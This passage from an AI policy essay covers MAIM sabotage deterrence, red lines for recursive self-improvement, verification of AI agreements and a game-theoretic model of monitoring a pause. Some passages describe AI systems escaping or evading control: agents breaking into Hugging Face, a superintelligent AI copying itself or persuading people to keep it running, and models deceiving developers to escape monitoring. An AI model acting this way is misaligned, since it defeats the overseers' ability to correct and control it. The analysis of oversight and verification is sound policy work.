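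The chance of successful sabotage is the chance of detecting the bid in time multiplied by the chance that the attack works. If these are 60% and 80%, the result is 48%, which is well above what deterrence requires in the first row, far below it in the second and just below it in the third. In the second row, a state would have to detect 97% of bids even if its attacks always worked.

A state can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might stop China from attempting one. Some American proposals from 2026 would strengthen that protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap, and recommends that the government commit to responses such as economic sanctions. *The AGI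 Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI projects more resilient, an idea taken from the Cold War. These recommendations are not official policy, but they would protect the projects that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They first argued that many of the dangers exist in any race for superintelligence. Governments would fear a rival's project, misread intelligence and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. An agreed escalation ladder and regular talks, they argued, would at least be better than improvised attacks.

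This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is less effective against Mazarr, who compares MAIM with another policy. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-assisted attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. If he is right, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and little reason to strike. But if progress is sudden, resilience may not protect that state, and dispersing AI projects would make a dangerous one harder to stop.

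The second reply is about how long a recursion would take. Abecassis worried that it might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Evidence from 2026 supports them on the period before full automation, since the changes that Anthropic and METR measured unfolded over months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible. But nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

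The same evidence strengthens the objection about the red line. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from 1% to 26%, and no day stood out as the moment for a rival to object. A government that had set a limit of 10% or 20% would have had to trust the company's own ratings. Evidence can also arrive late, as METR's assessment did. Foreign spies might learn of such a change sooner by reading internal documents, or they might miss it.

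Late evidence is a particular problem for an escalation ladder. Suppose a recursion takes twelve months and a rival needs nine to be sure of it. The rival then has three months to give warnings, wait for an answer, try limited sabotage and wait again. Escalating slowly reduces the risk of war by mistake, but it also uses up the time left to respond.

### Can an ambiguous red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja's third reply is that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Delaney, who considers arguments on both sides, adds that Russia does not know exactly which of its aircraft NATO members would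 shoot down for entering their airspace, but it would probably send more if it knew they would shoot down none.

These examples show that a threat can work even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. But unlike in AI development, both sides can tell what is happening. A state planning to black out a city knows what it is doing, and everyone notices when the lights go out. A pilot can tell which country is below, and radar crews can follow the aircraft. An AI developer may not know how close it is to a self-sustaining acceleration, and its rival knows even less. Without a reliable way to measure this, the developer would find it harder to obey a vague limit.

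The power grid example also poses a problem for MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the grid from cyberattack, a similar threat might protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on continuing talks to clarify the line and, if those failed, on the first acts of sabotage to show that a state had gone too far. But the target might not recognize covert sabotage. A developer whose training run failed for no obvious reason might spend weeks looking for a bug, like the debugging setting that crashed training jobs at Anthropic. The saboteur could claim responsibility, but that would make retaliation more likely.

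### From threats to inspections

The last main reply is that deterrence can lead to cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept inspections out of goodwill, but think states might prefer inspections to an unrestricted race or repeated sabotage. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because spies can learn something before inspections begin. Rough intelligence could support a limited threat, which might win better access and make later threats more precise. Whether this would work depends on how good the early intelligence is, and a state that believes it can hide its best work has little reason to accept inspections.

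Hendrycks and Khoja also give MAIM a more modest purpose than stopping a determined rival, which is to make development safer without ending the race. Suppose a recursion would be worth 100 to a state but has a 48% chance of being lost to sabotage, so its expected value is 52. If slower research under human supervision is worth 60 and rivals leave it alone, the state should choose the slower method. For this to work, rivals must be able to tell the two methods apart from outside, so it depends on the same red line.

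The two sides agree more about the solution than about the problem. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary if a recursion proves to be too close to superintelligence. An earlier line would give more time to respond, but it would also restrict a lot of harmless work. It also wouldn't catch everything if developers learned to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did.

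Delaney has put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China expects superintelligence under sole American control to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it acts and delays American AI development by at least six months, and if it acts, a 60% chance that the United States backs down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

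The figures are personal judgements, but they show how doubts accumulate. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance would put the overall probability at only about 51%. Delaney separately asks whether such an arrangement could last for years, and thinks the answer depends on verification.

### An AI that escapes and a developer who is not worried

Hendrycks and colleagues also want MAIM to reduce the danger that people lose control of an AI. MAIM could do so by discouraging a government or company from handing its research over to AI. Once an AI has escaped, threatening its developer does little good, because the developer would presumably stop the AI if it could. For example, no threat could have made OpenAI call off its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the company had not noticed it.

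Sabotage might also fail if it came after an AI had become superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues argue that such an AI could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to keep it running, and that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. If it had copied itself, destroying the data centre where it began would leave the other copies running. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state would punish if a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator attacked it.

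In principle, people could threaten the AI itself. An AI that pursues goals might avoid actions that would get it shut down. But deterrence also requires the threatened party to believe that it will be left alone if it complies, and people who feared an AI might shut it down even if it did. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation similar to Schelling's householder and burglar, in which people fear that the AI will gain power over them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side might then have reason to act first, even if both would rather cooperate. A stronger threat would put the AI in more danger and could hasten the attack it was meant to prevent.

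Deterrence is also harder when a developer does not believe in the danger. A developer who regards superintelligence as a fantasy can still fear sabotage, which would be harmful regardless, but will find it hard to believe that a foreign government would risk war to prevent superintelligence. Another developer might believe in superintelligence and feel sure of controlling it. Warnings about a shared catastrophe would not sway that developer, who would weigh only the chance of sabotage against an enormous prize.

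The government making the threat has to believe in the danger too. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical and turn out to be wrong, China might not threaten sabotage until it is too late.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They see one advantage in this, which is that leaders who do not believe in the danger are less likely to start a preventive war over it. They think such a war would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Threats of sabotage would also be most believable then, but there might be little time left for them to change anyone's mind.

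## Could a clear warning signal for AI be built?

Detecting a takeoff before it became unmistakable would give a government more time to act. Nuclear test bans are an encouraging precedent because governments extended them as detection methods improved.

### How test bans followed the instruments

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory. American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test in 1949. The treaty left out underground tests, because a small explosion could look like an earthquake on a distant seismograph. Only a visit to the site could settle the doubtful cases. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year, the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. Another obstacle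 to banning underground tests was that weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing.

RAND researchers calculated in 1959 that a state could cheat by setting off a test in a large underground cavity, which would muffle it. American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, and the seismic signal was about seventy times weaker than normal.

A treaty signed in 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The two sides now had to measure each explosion as well as detect it, and estimates from distant seismographs could be wrong by a factor of two. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because seismic waves pass more easily through the rock under the main Soviet test site than under Nevada, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In 1988 each side's scientists measured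 an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty took effect two years later.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, with a planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations. Stations in the network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although its yield was below one kiloton. But the treaty has never come into force, because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

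An AI agreement on this model would start with limits on things that outsiders can already detect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. The table assesses computing power and the other main candidates against the five properties of a clear signal.

| Candidate signal | Discrete event? | Reliable? | Time to respond | Shows who acted? | Known to everyone? |
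|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Yes, construction | Good for size, poor for purpose | Months or years | Shows the site, but not always the user | Yes, anyone can buy satellite images |
| Chip counts and locations | Yes, sales and shipments | Weakened by smuggling | Months or years | Shows the registered owner | Only if states share the register |
| Inspected training runs | Yes, the start of a run | Potentially good at declared sites, useless elsewhere | Probably weeks or months | Yes | Among the parties to an agreement |
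| Reports on research automation | Only with an agreed threshold | Depends on the company's honesty and methods | Depends on how often it reports | Yes | Not if they are confidential |
| Resident evaluators | Only with an agreed threshold | Probably the best on acceleration | Perhaps weeks | Yes | Only if they may publish |

The first three signals are based on clearer events, but those events concern the means of building AI. The last two could measure a takeoff more directly, but only if a company cooperates.

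### Large data centres and small ones

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from satellite images and public documents. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI computing. The images also show where builders demolished villages to make room. Huawei's documents indicate that the servers are designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye therefore infer that much of the campus is specialised for AI, but they think it probably serves many kinds of user.

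Electricity use is a second signal. One Nvidia H100 chip uses about 700 watts, similar to an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This draft treaty relies on satellites to find large sites and their power lines, and on electricity data to find unusual consumption. Inspectors would then visit. Electricity data is also less sensitive than most intelligence, so one government could show it to another without revealing a secret source, which would help turn one government's suspicion into something both know.

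A determined state might still hide a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power. It notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might be able to power a secret data centre without using the grid. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated how easily heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre on the seabed, and it was unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

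Many small sites may be easier to hide than one large centre. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700 chips, so 13 such sites could replace one 100,000-chip centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Small sites have no distinctive power signature, and hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power around the clock. Splitting a training run across sites slows it down because the chips have to exchange data over long distances, but engineers are getting better at splitting runs.

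Algorithmic progress makes dangerous projects even easier to hide. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and that training efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate for 2012 to 2023 that Forethought cites. Two years later, the same model would need 12,500 chips and about 16 megawatts. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the model would need only about 1,600 chips and 2 megawatts by then. A fixed limit on the size of data centres would therefore miss more dangerous projects each year. DeepSeek's R1 has already shown that outsiders can misjudge a developer's capabilities when they go by its hardware. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, AI projects are probably easy to observe while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

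### Following the chips

Chips may be easier to track than data centres are to find, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Regulators could register each chip when it leaves the factory and track its sale. They could also time a chip's reply to a coded message from a server in a known place, which would help to verify the chip's location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine.

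Export controls test how well governments can track chips, and the results are poor. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. One importer in the study had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. Smuggling might be harder if China helped to enforce the rules, as it would have to under an agreement. But inspectors would also need to find chips that nobody had registered before the agreement began.

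### Inspecting a training run

Inspectors could check what the chips at a declared data centre are computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report how much computing power a training run used, or which techniques, without exposing the model, but a rival would have to trust those chips.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check an operator's claims about what its AI chips are doing. A tap on the network cables copies the data passing between machines, and simple, secure hardware records a digital fingerprint of the data so that nobody can change the record later. Inspectors repeat some of the work on other machines and compare the results. If they match, the chips did the work the operator declared. The inspectors work in a room with no outside connection, which is meant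 to keep the operator's secrets from leaving with them.

Engineers have begun to build this equipment on a small scale. The engineering firm Amodo is making a pilot version for one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A startup called Lucid Computing is testing similar methods on a few racks. A government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures too. These trials are useful, but a large training run may use thousands of racks.

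Even perfect inspection of declared sites would reveal nothing about undeclared ones. It might also miss a takeoff at a declared site, because a better algorithm can come out of many small experiments that are each permitted. Inspectors would learn more if they knew whether AI or people had designed the experiments. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power spent on experiments designed mainly by AI with the amount spent on those designed mainly by people. A rising share for AI would show that the company increasingly trusted AI's judgement about research. But no network tap can measure this share, so inspectors would depend on the company's own records.

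### Reports and resident evaluators

Governments could require companies to hand over such records. Toner and colleagues describe a two-level system in which companies would give the government detailed confidential information and the public a more general account. The US government might be able to demand the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives it wide powers over industry.

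A strict rule could also reduce what companies tell the government. Some workshop participants with government experience said AI companies already shared useful information informally. If disclosure became a legal duty, company lawyers might want more control over it. A strict rule could also lock in indicators that soon went out of date. For foreign companies, Toner and colleagues suggest intelligence collection instead.

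Evaluators stationed permanently at an AI company would depend less on what the company chose to write down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The closest equivalent in AI so far is METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. A permanent team could track the same measures every month and might notice an acceleration long before an occasional visitor would.

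An evaluator's warning would be worth little if the company could remove the evidence behind it, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR also has close ties to the industry it monitors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, so it had a financial interest in how investors read the result. A government could reduce these problems by appointing the evaluators and giving them the right to report directly to it. Rival governments would be harder to satisfy, because the access an evaluator needs would also be useful to a spy.

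### Choosing a threshold

Someone still has to decide which reading should set off an alarm. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, began an $875,000 project on this question for recursive self-improvement. IST (2026) acknowledged that there was no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute expects gradual improvement rather than a single breakthrough.

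The definition in IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires a repeated loop that makes the system "meaningfully more capable", so using AI to fix a bug would not qualify. But "meaningfully" does not specify how large each improvement must be. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, IST's Krystal Jackson starts by asking how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development.

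In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, included a numerical threshold for research acceleration. A model would cross it by making two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, possible in one year. Anthropic measured progress by "effective" training compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly thousandfold growth in one year.

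This definition measures takeoff itself, including the algorithmic progress that satellites miss. But like the 150-kiloton limit, it sets a threshold on a continuous scale, so it needs an accurate measurement. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, was too wide to show whether the company had doubled its pace. METR also used a later baseline, so a company could have doubled its pace by one standard but not the other. The superpowers settled their argument about yields partly by measuring explosions together. AI companies could similarly apply a common method to one another's past models, but each would have to reveal a good deal about its research.

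State laws in the United States mostly rely on reports made after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

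A company could go through a rapid takeoff without an incident of this kind and so have nothing to report. Many incidents may also fall short of the legal definition. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases are not known to have caused harm.

One provision of California's law comes closer to measuring takeoff, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company that judged its research to be accelerating dangerously might have to say so in that summary. But the law does not require companies to measure acceleration, and Toner and colleagues conclude that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice does much to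 reveal how far companies have automated research. The Illinois audits could help if auditors check whether companies follow their own safety policies, since a policy may contain a threshold like Anthropic's.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

If two countries agreed on a limit and stopped advancing AI, each would still worry that the other was continuing in secret. Gan models this and finds that the agreement becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, even if neither country cheats.

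In the main example, one country leads by six months when the pause begins. The follower normally progresses through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. At first, the leader's ideas account for 81% of its progress. If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries stop and the follower later resumes in secret, it still has the same gap to close, but data centres have grown in the meantime. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a country's capacity for research doubles every year. The later the follower resumes, the more capacity it has, so it catches up sooner and the leader has less time to respond. Catching up takes 8.6 months after a 12-month pause and 5.74 months after a 24-month pause.

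Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within that window. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and 1 if the rival finds out and restarts. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, honesty pays when

2.5 ≥ *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2

which means that *q* has to be at least 32%. Gan assumes that inspectors discover cheating at a steady average rate of *m* times a month. Over a window of *w* months, they catch the cheat with probability

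*q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

and this reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. If the window halves, the rate of discovery therefore has to double.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race, neither will pay more than 1.5. The highest rate they will pay for is therefore 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month, and the shortest window in which this can deter cheating is

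0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.89 months

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to trust each other.

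The exact month depends heavily on the assumptions, which Gan varies one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
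| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, with no copying | Never holds |

With half-price monitoring, the 31.8-month limit comes from the planned 36-month pause. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

Surprisingly weak monitoring can deter a calculating government from cheating, but it would not reassure a rival that doubts that government's judgement. At the start of the pause, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme are good enough to deter, because a calculating government would not accept a 32% chance of losing the benefits of cooperation. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If the leading country wanted to keep that figure down to 10%, monitoring would cost 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay.

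Gan stresses that the payoffs and costs are illustrative. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, but a false one could restart the race by mistake. It treats the moment the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive, but in the example, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field. The shrinking window therefore matters only if the follower's temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

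The model can also show when cooperation becomes possible. Its underlying scenario has an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, rather than the 40% in the payoffs above. A leader that believed the higher figure would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than race, so its threat to restart the race would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. With the original monitoring costs, cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

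The window shrinks because computing power grows, and Gan takes that growth as given. An agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would keep the follower's catch-up time from falling, if inspectors could verify the limit. Chip counts would then have a second use, even though they cannot detect a takeoff.

### Plan A and the Manchester Compact

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend, rather than predict, in *AI 2040*. In their scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

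AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also deals directly with algorithmic progress, by making all AI research public. Outsiders could then see much more clearly how fast the field was moving, but a hidden project could read the same research. The scenario assumes that such a project might have the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. With a quarter of one percent of the world's computing power, it would probably progress slowly. Running 500,000 actual H100s would take about 650 megawatts, more than twice the capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, although newer chips would need less.

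Plan A's pause lasts five years, compared with 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The two are not directly comparable, because Gan's pause begins with less capable AI. But Plan A would probably need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or limits on the growth of computing power. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the openness but objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. If so, the two governments might disagree about what to do even if inspectors told them exactly what was happening.

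Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about whether to pause. Dario Amodei signed the employees' statement in July, but on 30 November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thought companies could build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He argued that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the offer was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

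Governments have so far proposed less. On the day Amodei's essay was published, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The announced topics do not include the speed of AI research, although negotiators could add it to the risks that developers have to disclose.
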